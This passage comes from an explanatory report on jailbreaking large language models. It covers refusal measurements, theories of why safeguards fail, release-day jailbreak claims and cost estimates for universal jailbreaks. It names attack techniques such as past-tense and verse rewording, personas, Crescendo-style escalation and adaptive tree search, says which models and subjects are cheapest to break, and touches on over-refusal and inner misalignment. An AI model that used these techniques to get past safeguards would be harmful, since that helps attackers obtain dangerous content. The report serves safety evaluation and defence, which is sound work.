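that is, when h is less than 99 times b. The right choice depends on who is asking and how much damage an attacker could do, and neither appears in the text. A better concept of harm would help with estimating h but couldn't identify the ten attackers. The user could add that they work in security, but an attacker can write the same sentence. This problem also lies behind the dispute over Claude Fable 5 and dual-use code.

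The clearest measurements of how models handle such requests come from biology. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. The prompts in each set gave the same task but named different target proteins, one a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one from a tightly regulated toxin or organism. They sent each of the 141 prompts five times to 19 models, whose refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Developers evidently disagree about which requests to refuse, or some models refuse more or less than their developers intended.

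A high refusal rate can come from caution or from an inability to tell the prompts apart. To separate these, the researchers used Youden's J, a measure of how well a test distinguishes two groups. Applied to refusals, it is

J = share of risky prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused.

A model that refuses 95% of both the risky and the harmless prompts scores 0, while one that refuses 80% of the risky prompts and 5% of the harmless ones scores 0.75. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the risky prompts.

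99.8% of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues infer that the refusals came from the company's system for serving the models rather than from case-by-case reasoning. If so, the scores for Claude reflect a filter's concept of harm as much as the model's.

They also tried four alternative system prompts with five of the models, using 36 of the prompts. Refusal rates varied by 27 to 87 percentage points in the three models from other companies, but by at most 6.7 points in the two Claude models. Many models evidently rely heavily on a sentence or two of context that they can't verify. Ignoring it makes a model harder to deceive but less useful to honest people.

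The score uses a protein's legal classification as a proxy for how risky a request is, but designing a molecule that binds to a toxin might be a step towards an antidote. Weidener and colleagues describe their prompts as legitimate research and say it is an open question whether cautious refusals on such topics prevent much harm or mainly obstruct scientists. A model that refused everything about regulated toxins would score well without understanding why anyone was asking.

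### Do models lack the concept of harm?

People disagree about what these failures show. One possibility is that chatbots can talk about harm without having the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) use the term "Potemkin understanding" for a model that explains a concept correctly but misapplies it in ways that no person who understood it would. Their work wasn't about jailbreaks, but the description seems to fit a chatbot that labels a request as dangerous when it is in plain English but answers it when it is in verse or Zulu. The shifts in activations and the false alarms on XSTest support this view, since a concept that changes with the wording looks more like a collection of clues than an understanding of consequences.

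However, the models in Wang and colleagues' study classified requests almost perfectly when asked to. Kwon's small model still refused harmful requests when their alarming words were removed. Zhao and colleagues also showed, by reversing the question, that the harm signal affects a model's judgement as well as its refusals.

The near-perfect classification is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that relied on vocabulary could also have done well. Wang and colleagues had shown that a classifier based on word counts could usually separate harmful and harmless collections of this kind with more than 95% accuracy. The cleaned requests, in which bread replaces bombs, for example, would have been a harder test, but the reported classification results cover only the original collections. Kwon's results are harder to dismiss, although they come from small models and plain requests.

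### Do they know the rule but not follow it?

A forum essay, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, argues that models understand harm but haven't adopted the rule against helping with it. Inner misalignment means that a model has learned a different objective from the intended one, which produces the right behaviour in training but not elsewhere. The essay treats jailbreaks as a test of the view that capable models will naturally adopt simple human values.

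According to the essay, models have read enough to know that people disapprove of helping with, say, a nerve agent attack. Nobody rewarded them for giving such help, so the training signal was clear. Companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent jailbreaks and have been trying for years, yet simple tricks, such as translating a request or putting it in the past tense, have kept working. The essay concludes that models learned narrow substitutes for the rule, which happen to produce refusals on requests like those in training.

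The best evidence for this view comes from cases where the model complies even though its harm signal or written reasoning still registers the danger. On this view, such cases also answer the objection that jailbreaks are merely a robustness problem, since a model that breaks a rule it has learned hasn't simply misread the request.

In the comments under the essay, one reader argues that a language model can simulate many characters, and that a persona jailbreak replaces the well-behaved assistant with a different character without corrupting the assistant's values. The author replies that the safety of the whole system is what matters, and that a developer who can't keep the model in the well-behaved character still has a problem.

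The same commenter points out that some jailbreaks deceive the assistant by inventing circumstances in which answering would be right. In these cases, the assistant may have sound values but judge people poorly. A moral excuse shouldn't make any difference to an assistant with no moral rules. This explains sob stories and fake authorisations well, but not meaningless suffixes or encoded text, which make no false claim.

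The essay argues convincingly that refusal training generalises poorly, but less convincingly that this amounts to misalignment in the stronger sense of pursuing some other objective. A model that fails to refuse in Zulu may only have learned to refuse inconsistently, while ordinarily doing what users ask.

### Would any boundary give way under enough pressure?

A more mundane explanation is that attackers can find mistakes in almost any boundary a machine has learned. Image classifiers are the best-known example. In the 2010s, researchers found that they could make an accurate classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels so slightly that people saw no difference. The classifiers worked well on typical images but failed on the rare ones that somebody had searched for. Few people took these failures as evidence that every classifier's accuracy was fake or that classifiers had a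 hidden goal of mislabeling photographs.

The arithmetic favours the attacker. Suppose a model wrongly answers one disguised request in 1,000, and each try is independent. An attacker who makes 1,000 tries has a probability of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

of getting at least one answer. The model would look excellent in an ordinary test and still usually fail against this attacker.

Adversarial suffixes largely fit this view. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the suffix search produced prompts that worked on 40 of 100 requests with Llama-2-7B. The same prompts worked on 30 with GPT-3.5 but on none with Llama-2-13B or GPT-4. Only one still worked on Llama-2-7B when the prompts were paraphrased first. Prompts this fragile seem to exploit quirks of a particular model and don't show that it lacks a concept of harm.

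But many jailbreaks need hardly any search. Rewording a request once, in the past tense or as a poem, was often enough. These are ordinary ways of writing, and they worked on models from several companies, which suggests that the models share a gap. A person who understood the request in prose would rarely be fooled by the same request in verse.

Defence is not hopeless just because some attack succeeds. One commenter on the essay compares jailbreaks with passwords: a password-protected system also has an input that defeats it, and the defender only needs to make that input too hard to find. Another commenter cited a paper as mathematical proof that a suitable prompt can make any possible behaviour almost certain, but withdrew the claim after rereading the paper. How much search an attack takes is therefore more informative than whether one exists.

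### What would tell these explanations apart?

Each explanation predicts different results for disguised requests. To test these predictions, researchers would need to ask the model to judge each complete prompt as well as answer it, vary how much an attacker searches, and train the model on some disguises while testing it on others.

| Explanation | Model's verdict on the disguised prompt | Effect of training on a few disguises | Effect of more searching |
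|---|---|---|---|
| No real concept of harm | Often wrong, even on simple disguises | Little help with unfamiliar ones | Little search needed |
| Knows but doesn't act on it | Right, even when it complies | Linking verdicts to answers helps with unfamiliar disguises | Little search needed until the link is trained |
| Good boundary with rare gaps | Right on simple disguises, wrong on specially optimised ones | Attacks become more expensive to find | Success rises steadily with effort |

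The test would need harmless versions of the same prompts, because otherwise a model could get every verdict right by calling all roleplay, verse or Zulu harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues' matched requests would be a good starting point. The researchers also found a similar internal pattern with automatically generated roleplay prompts, so the test needn't depend on four roleplays they wrote themselves.

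The model's verdict could still mislead, because asking whether a request is harmful prompts the model to look for harm. To reduce this problem, the researchers could measure the harm signal while the model answers normally, using a probe that had passed Wang and colleagues' test with cleaned requests. If the signal was strong while the model complied and its verdict was correct, that would be evidence against the explanation that it lacks the concept of harm. If the signal was weak and the verdict wrong on the same prompts, the disguise probably hid the harm from the model.

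The results so far differ by attack. Chua and colleagues' persona prompts left Llama's harm signal high, but their rewritten prompts didn't. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense training carried over to new topics, so GPT-3.5 Turbo could connect that disguise with harm once it had examples. They didn't test whether the training carried over to other disguises, which would best show whether a model lacks the concept or has it but doesn't use it.

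## Why are new models jailbroken within hours or days?

Before releasing a model, developers train and test it against known ways to disguise harmful requests, yet someone often claims a jailbreak within a day or two. The evidence for these claims ranges from a few screenshots to repeated tests by a government institute. Jailbreaks come this quickly for several reasons, including that some techniques from older models still work and that many people try.

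### Claims made just after release

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in early August 2025. *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (Gülen, 2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak within hours. The post included screenshots that appeared to show instructions for making methamphetamine, petrol bombs, the nerve agent VX and malware. Gülen dates the release to 7 August, which can't be right because Pliny's post is dated 6 August. The article reports no confirmation from OpenAI or an outside tester. Ye and colleagues later jailbroke both models with forged reasoning, which makes Pliny's claim plausible, although their attack was different.

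OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after about 5,000 hours of testing by people trying to make it misbehave. At least three groups said they had jailbroken it within a day, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. NeuralTrust reported getting instructions for a Molotov cocktail in three messages by asking for a story and then for more detail. Tenable reported the same result in four messages by posing as a student interested in history. SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and gave the model a safety score of 13.6% without a system prompt and 57.1% with a basic one.

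These companies described their methods, so outsiders can check more than they could from a screenshot. But Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025) identifies SPLX and NeuralTrust as security vendors, so they had a commercial reason to publicise weaknesses. OpenAI told SC Media that it was continually improving its safeguards, but neither confirmed nor denied the claims.

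Anthropic disputed Pliny's June 2026 claim about Claude Fable 5. It said that some of the published outputs had not come from Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. This may be because Fable 5 hands over to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and a screenshot may not show which model wrote an answer. Anthropic said the other outputs contained only general information that was already public. It also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

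Anthropic acknowledged that users can coax a model into continuing after it has refused, and called this a long-standing limitation of nearly all language models. So the two sides may mainly disagree about whether getting past the model's refusals counts as a jailbreak when the classifiers still work. Anthropic later withdrew Fable 5 over a technique that had prompted US export controls, and restored it by 1 July with a new classifier (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

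### Jailbreaks found before release

The best-confirmed jailbreaks come from outside testers who worked with the developer before launch. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

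The institute then tested GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing, often within hours. Some kept working through long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

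The testers had help that ordinary attackers lack. They could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the exact wording of its policies, and immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. We therefore can't infer from their speed how quickly a member of the public would succeed. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. The universal jailbreaks it did find for Grok 4.5 show that the model was vulnerable, but not how soon after release it was first jailbroken.

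GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported changing which requests the model answers and which it refuses, after noticing that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a similar setback in biology. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, tested an early version of the model with the biology classifiers switched off. This version refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about evading the safety screening of DNA orders, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with all safeguards running had blocked every request from the start. SecureBio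 didn't use a jailbreak, but the result shows that a new model can fail to refuse requests that its predecessors refused.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, eight days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. It seems that nobody made a well-publicised claim to have jailbroken either model in its first weeks. Stronger safeguards may explain this, but some attackers may have kept their methods private, so the lack of publicity is weak evidence of safety.

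### Why social media and system cards disagree

A model can look very hard to jailbreak in its developer's system card and easy to jailbreak in social media posts. Davies, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, explains that both can be accurate because safeguards vary by subject. The institute took about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological requests, but only about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Developers focus on the subjects they consider most dangerous, so a hacker who wants a screenshot on release day can choose an easier subject. The two GPT-5 claims about Molotov cocktails fit this explanation.

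News coverage also makes jailbreaks look easier than they are, because people announce successes and rarely announce failures. Pliny's record is harder to dismiss as luck, since Gülen reports that the hacker had jailbroken nearly every major OpenAI release within hours or days for about a year and a half. But we can't infer from one skilled attacker's successes how hard it would be for someone without that experience to do the same.

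### Why old techniques work on new models

Attackers can usually build on existing techniques. Pliny jailbroke gpt-oss with the same basic approach used in earlier jailbreaks of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, though Pliny said it "took some tweakin". Tenable used a technique similar to Crescendo, a known attack that starts with innocent questions and gradually asks for more. NeuralTrust combined its own technique, Echo Chamber, with storytelling.

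Such techniques carry over partly because the models are similar. Developers pretrain on overlapping web text, so their models acquire many of the same abilities and habits, including the tendency to continue an answer that begins by complying. Developers also use similar safety training, which may leave similar gaps. Past-tense questions and poems, for example, worked on models from several companies.

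The suffixes that Lin and colleagues found by computer search carried over less reliably, probably because they depended more on the quirks of one model.

Shared data and methods are only part of the explanation. After imitation training on identical examples, Llama and Gemma were especially vulnerable to roleplay, but Qwen wasn't, so what a model learned before safety training evidently matters too. The developer's effort also seems to matter, since companies differ widely in how well their models resist harmful requests written in verse. Outsiders can't easily separate these causes without the companies' training data.

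A new model can be much more capable than its predecessor without being much harder to jailbreak. Davies compared models' resistance in a public attack competition with their scores on a test of difficult science questions. The more capable models tended to resist slightly better, but capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the large improvements in some models to targeted work, such as separate classifiers and extra training against attacks. A developer that does little of this work can therefore release a much more capable model that still has many of the old weaknesses.

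### Public collections of jailbreaks

Attackers also share their prompts. Pliny maintains a public collection covering models from several companies, and more than 10,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it by August 2025. Newcomers can try these prompts without understanding why they work, and more experienced attackers can study them for techniques to adapt.

Developers can read the same collections. OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. This should stop many exact copies and may also help with close variants, as training on past-tense examples did for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

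An attacker can combine techniques that are individually weak, as Chowdhury and colleagues did with the parts of a roleplay. The number of combinations grows quickly; ten techniques, for example, make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, and the attacker can also vary the wording and order.

### Many more people start trying

A release greatly increases the number and variety of attempts. On the first day, 1,000 people could match GPT-5's 5,000 hours of testing by spending five hours each, and they would bring different languages, occupations and ideas. Some people who attempt jailbreaks want attention or customers, and others are curious or want the harmful output. OpenAI also offered $500,000 in a public challenge to find new risks in gpt-oss.

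Developers can automate part of their search for jailbreaks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, but the UK institute still found new ones in every round. An automated search can try an enormous number of variations on the ideas built into it, but a person may think of an approach it didn't include.

The developer also has to block every workable approach to a dangerous request, while an attacker needs only one. Once an attacker publishes a successful prompt, thousands of other people can use it without repeating the search, so the first success can matter much more than the average success rate.

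### New abilities create new openings

New models have abilities that earlier models lacked, and safety training may not cover some of them, as it didn't cover reading Base64 in 2023. A more recent example is agentic work, in which a model uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal. The developer then has to prevent harm across a long series of actions, each of which might look innocent on its own.

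Several of the UK institute's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 worked on tasks of this kind. OpenAI later said GPT-6 Astra was more robust "including across longer trajectories", meaning longer series of steps. This suggests that testing an agent only in short conversations is not enough.

New abilities are not the main explanation for public claims of release-day jailbreaks, though. The GPT-5 jailbreaks relied on stories, questions about history and simple ways of obscuring text, all of which had worked on earlier models. New abilities matter more for what an attacker can gain, because jailbreaking a model that can find and exploit software flaws is more dangerous than getting a model to produce a recipe already in books.

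### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Even a very low success rate can lead to a quick jailbreak if enough people try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. The chance of at least one success is then

1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

after 1,000 attempts, or about 1%. After a million attempts it is about 99.995%. An even chance takes roughly 69,000 attempts. If a chatbot has 100 million users, and one in a thousand of them tries ten times, they make a million attempts between them.

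The same calculation shows why testing before release can miss the problem. A developer that makes 1,000 attempts at this success rate has a 99% chance of finding nothing. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 attempts with no successes. Those attempts would also have to resemble the ones real attackers make, or the developer would learn little about the released model.

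Real attempts are not independent, however. Sending the same prompt a million times may amount to a single attempt if the model always picks its most probable answer. Some requests are also much harder to jailbreak than others. Suppose half of them have a success rate of two in 100,000 and the other half can't be jailbroken. The average success rate is still one in 100,000, but even a million attempts at each request would succeed on only half of them.

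Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment shows how large this effect can be. A single past-tense rewording succeeded on 57% of requests with GPT-4o. If all the requests were equally difficult and every attempt were independent, the chance that one would survive 20 rewordings would be

0.43²⁰ ≈ 0.00000005,

or about one in 20 million. The actual success rate after up to 20 rewordings was 88%, so 12 of the 100 requests survived. Repeated attempts helped a lot, but the simple formula greatly exaggerated how much.

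The formula can also underestimate the chances of an attacker who learns from each response. Someone who gets a partial answer from one framing can build on it, so later attempts are more likely to succeed. Developers can respond while the attempts are under way. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card*, OpenAI monitors accounts for repeated attempts to obtain dangerous help and may restrict or ban them. This makes a million attempts from one account much easier to stop than ten attempts each from 100,000 people. But if those people share what they learn, banning the first successful account won't remove the jailbreak.

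### Must some jailbreak always remain?

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023) argues that no amount of safety training could eliminate jailbreaks. It treats a model as a mixture of two components, one that produces acceptable text and one that produces harmful text. The harmful component may have very little influence at first, but each sentence of a prompt that is more typical of harmful text than of acceptable text raises the odds that the model will continue with harmful text.

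In a simplified version of the argument,

new odds = original odds × Lᵏ,

where k is the number of sentences and L is how many times more probable each sentence is under the harmful component. If the original odds are one to a million and L is 10, six sentences make the two components equally influential and nine raise the odds to 1,000 to 1. If safety training lowered the original odds by another factor of 1,000, the attacker would need only three more sentences.

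If a behaviour keeps any probability at all, some prompt can bring it out, and longer prompts can make it more probable. This conclusion assumes that the model behaves like a mixture of harmful and harmless components, and that the attacker has sentences that favour the harmful one. Safety training could make these assumptions fail, for instance by teaching the model to treat text typical of a jailbreak as a reason to refuse.

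Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They divide each prompt into a concept, such as how to make a cake, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker can change only the query. They also treat each possible answer as a whole passage of text rather than token by token.

The first part of their argument concerns pretraining. If a fraction α of the pretraining prompts involve harmful concepts, they show that, with high probability,

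average error on harmful prompts ≤ (average training error + s) / α.

The error measures how far the model's answers differ from those in the real world, on a scale from 0 to 1, and s is a small allowance for the limited amount of training data. If the two terms in brackets add up to 0.01 and α is 0.05, the error on harmful prompts is at most 0.2, so the model has learned to imitate harmful answers fairly well. If α is only 0.001, the limit becomes 10, which doesn't constrain the error because it can never exceed 1. Removing harmful text from the pretraining data lowers α, so it can weaken this part of the argument.

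The second part concerns safety training. Suppose a harmful concept has only three possible answers, one harmful and two safe. The model gives each answer a probability, and the three probabilities add up to 1, so each possible set of probabilities can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Su and colleagues define the "harmful zone" as the region where the total probability of harmful answers reaches a chosen threshold. Safety training moves the point for a plainly worded request out of this zone, and an attacker tries to move it back by changing the request.

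The proof limits how much of the space an attacker can't reach, which gives a minimum chance that a jailbreak exists. The result also depends on the threshold for the harmful zone. With a 1% threshold, a prompt could count as a jailbreak even if the model refused it 99 times out of 100. This threshold is reasonable if the attacker can keep trying, since 300 independent attempts would give about a 95% chance of a harmful answer.

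The most debatable assumption is that safety-trained models can still produce harmful answers. Su and colleagues support it with earlier experiments that got such answers by changing how these models chose among probable tokens. But the assumption could fail if a developer kept the dangerous knowledge out of pretraining or managed to remove it later. The argument also doesn't cover the classifiers around the model.

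Better training can still help even if both arguments are correct. Su and colleagues propose a change to the usual preference training that made models safer on AdvBench and HarmBench without reducing their score on a test of general conversation. A jailbreak can also exist without anyone finding it soon. If one attempt in 100,000 succeeds against a model, a million independent attempts will almost certainly find a jailbreak, and the model is likely to lose its safeguards on release day. If one in a trillion succeeds, the same million attempts have only about a one-in-a-million chance of finding one.

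## How hard are current models to jailbreak?

The effort needed to jailbreak a leading model ranges from a few dollars' worth of automated queries to many hours of expert work, and some attempts find no jailbreak. It depends on the model, the subject, and what the tester counts as a jailbreak. FAR.AI's leaderboard, which Timm and colleagues prepared in July 2026, compares four leading models using the same attacks and the same definition of success.

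### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

Timm and colleagues broke known jailbreaks into 67 reusable techniques. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves, for example inside a story or a technical document. Another 21 strengthen an attack, perhaps with a persona or a false claim of authority. Of the rest, 17 change the form of the text and six are follow-up messages. Most of the techniques came from published papers, code repositories and online forums. The researchers rewrote them because they expected that developers had already blocked the widely shared versions.

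These techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers tested 1,000 random ones, plus 500 that one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) put together by hand.

Running all 1,500 combinations on all 360 requests and four models would have taken more than two million conversations, so the researchers used three stages. They first tried every combination on eight requests from each of the five subject areas. A combination advanced for a particular model and subject if it worked on at least four of the eight. The second stage kept this 50% threshold but used 24 new requests per subject. The third used all 72 requests in the subject, and a combination had to succeed on at least 75% of them to count as universal.

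The first stage probably screened out few strong techniques. A technique that works on three quarters of requests has about a 97% chance of passing it, compared with about 0.5% for one that works on a tenth.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
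| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's pool was half the size of the random one, so expertise made an even bigger difference than the counts alone show. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one subject, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. For these two models, the expert's combinations and the random ones worked best in nearly the same subjects, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean an identical order).

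None of 1,000 random combinations of the 67 techniques was a universal jailbreak, which means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about three in 1,000 such combinations are. That is reassuring about these techniques, but it doesn't cover other methods, such as those the UK AI Security Institute used to jailbreak GPT-5.6.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a widely used open-weight model, is easier to jailbreak than any model on the leaderboard. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that low-skill attackers got past its built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every subject it tested.

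### Two ways to price a jailbreak

FAR.AI published two kinds of dollar figure, which are easy to confuse. The first is the average cost per universal jailbreak, calculated by dividing the amount spent on random search against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The average was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies total spending of about $3,700 and $5,000, respectively.

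FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok in every subject. The detailed results contradict this, because Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak in biology. A jailbreak counted towards the $58 average even if it was universal in only one subject.

An average doesn't show what a real attacker would pay, since the attacker needs only one jailbreak and many of the 63 may be variations on the same idea. The second figure estimates how much an attacker would spend before finding one universal jailbreak and confirming that it was reliable. This imaginary attacker takes combinations in random order and tries each on eight requests. Those that work on at least half go on to a full test of 103 requests, enough to distinguish fairly reliably between a technique that works 75% of the time and one that works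 85% of the time. The expected cost is

price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × redundancy.

Redundancy is 1 if the successful combinations are all different, and it rises as they become more alike. A pool whose successes all rely on the same idea is harder to search than one with as many unrelated successes.

Suppose an attempt costs $0.10, and one combination in ten passes the first test. The attacker makes eight attempts with every combination and another 95 with a tenth of them, so the average is

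8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts.

If one combination in 20 passes both tests, the attacker expects to try 20 of them. With a redundancy of 2, the cost is

$0.10 × 17.5 × 20 × 2 = $70.

An attacker who skipped the screening test and gave every combination the full test would pay $0.10 × 103 × 20 × 2 = $412. Screening greatly reduced the estimated cost for the real models too. For chemical requests to Grok 4.5, the estimate was $102 with screening and $719 without.

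| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

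A model's weakest subject can differ between the two measures. Cyber was Grok's cheapest subject by average spend, at $24 per jailbreak, but by expected spend it was the most expensive of the four subjects in which Grok failed.

The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound for cases where the search found nothing. It is the same for every model, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to jailbreak. It also stays the same when the attacker skips the first test, which is hard to reconcile with the formula because screening with that test should save the most money when nearly every combination fails. The true minimum for an efficient attacker may therefore be well below $14,200.

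Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind these estimates, and the ranking of the models never changed. Both measures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a jailbreak would cost.

### How long people take

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures difficulty in hours of expert work. Its testers took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. That is about 40 times as long, but two models are too few to show a trend. AISI also jailbroke GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 within hours, so the effort required has not kept growing at that rate. According to Davies, the team had jailbroken every leading model it tested.

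The institute's testers have expertise and access that most attackers lack. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, ran tests that came closer to what an outsider would face. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Investigators used two of the platforms to plan a bombing and two to plan an attack on the electricity grid. Each platform took under 12 hours to produce a plan that GAO considered feasible, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

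GAO used the platforms' spring 2026 versions and didn't disclose which platform produced which plan, so readers can't use its results to rank them. Choosing a target and a time takes much less technical knowledge than making a chemical weapon, and developers may guard against it less closely. But two of the platforms also provided information on building a bomb, which is one of the subjects on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

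### Attacks that respond to refusals

FAR.AI tested only static attacks, which are fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which use the model's replies to improve the next attempt, because these are expensive to run on hundreds of requests. They acknowledged that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most resistant models.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested both kinds on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and later added Fable 5.1. An open-weight model with its refusals removed wrote the adaptive prompts without a human expert's help. The 7,826 harmful requests covered a much wider range than FAR.AI's, from malware and child exploitation to insults and copyright infringement.

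Franco used four kinds of attack. Tree search develops several versions of a prompt and keeps the most promising. In repeated rewriting, the attacker revises a prompt after each refusal. Persuasion reframes the request once, without using the model's replies. The fourth kind, fixed disguises, includes encodings and standard role plays.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
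| Tree search (adaptive) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting (adaptive) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

The row for repeated rewriting is the least reliable, because Franco ran that attack on only some of the requests. Even so, adaptive attacks worked far better than fixed disguises. The disguises almost never worked in about 47,000 attempts against each model, whereas tree search succeeded on between one request in 20 and one in 11. It usually needed little searching, and about half of its apparent successes against the two Fable models came at the first step.

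These results are compatible with FAR.AI not finding a universal jailbreak for either Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. Franco's attacker could write a new prompt for each request, while FAR.AI was looking for one technique that worked on most requests about a subject. A model can resist every such technique and still give hundreds of harmful answers to prompts tailored to individual requests.

Fable 5.1 was much more vulnerable to persuasion than Fable 5, although it was newer. Franco had switched to a different attacking model before testing Fable 5.1, which may account for part of the increase. Franco is confident that vulnerability increased, but not about how much. Success rates also varied widely by subject, which the averages don't show. Across tree search and persuasion, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 45.6% of attempts to get help with psychological manipulation, but only about 1% of those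 on cybersecurity.

### Refusing more often is not the same as being harder to trick

Many of Franco's prompts got no reply. Opus 4.8 replied to 91% of the tree-search and persuasion prompts, Fable 5.1 to 76% and Fable 5 to 56%. Among the prompts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that Fable 5 did better against tree search largely because it declined to engage.

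That comparison is also flawed, because the three models' rates come from different sets of prompts, and Fable 5 may have replied mainly to the most innocent-looking ones. If an outer filter blocked the rest, as FAR.AI's results for Fable 5 suggest, the attacker still got nothing from those prompts. For persuasion, the models' rates remained far apart among the prompts that got a reply, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%.

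A chatbot that never replied would get a perfect score on every test described so far. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) avoids this problem with an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. Refusing harmful requests counts for more, because the index mainly covers harms that almost everyone condemns. The index also tests open-weight models without any classifiers.

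### Results for the autumn 2026 models

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, has published results for several models released since FAR.AI's July results. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt, using one or more messages, obtains help with chemical or biological weapons.

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
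| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success on biology after about 24 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 with Gemini 4 Neon. These rates can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's counts, because one success is much less than a universal jailbreak. They suggest that OpenAI's models are still harder to jailbreak than Google's, but by a factor of two to four, which is a smaller gap than the one on the leaderboard.

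Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack models without knowing which one they are facing. In a November 2026 contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant of 24 models, and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the least resistant. By the company's count, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded even once, so skill evidently matters here too.

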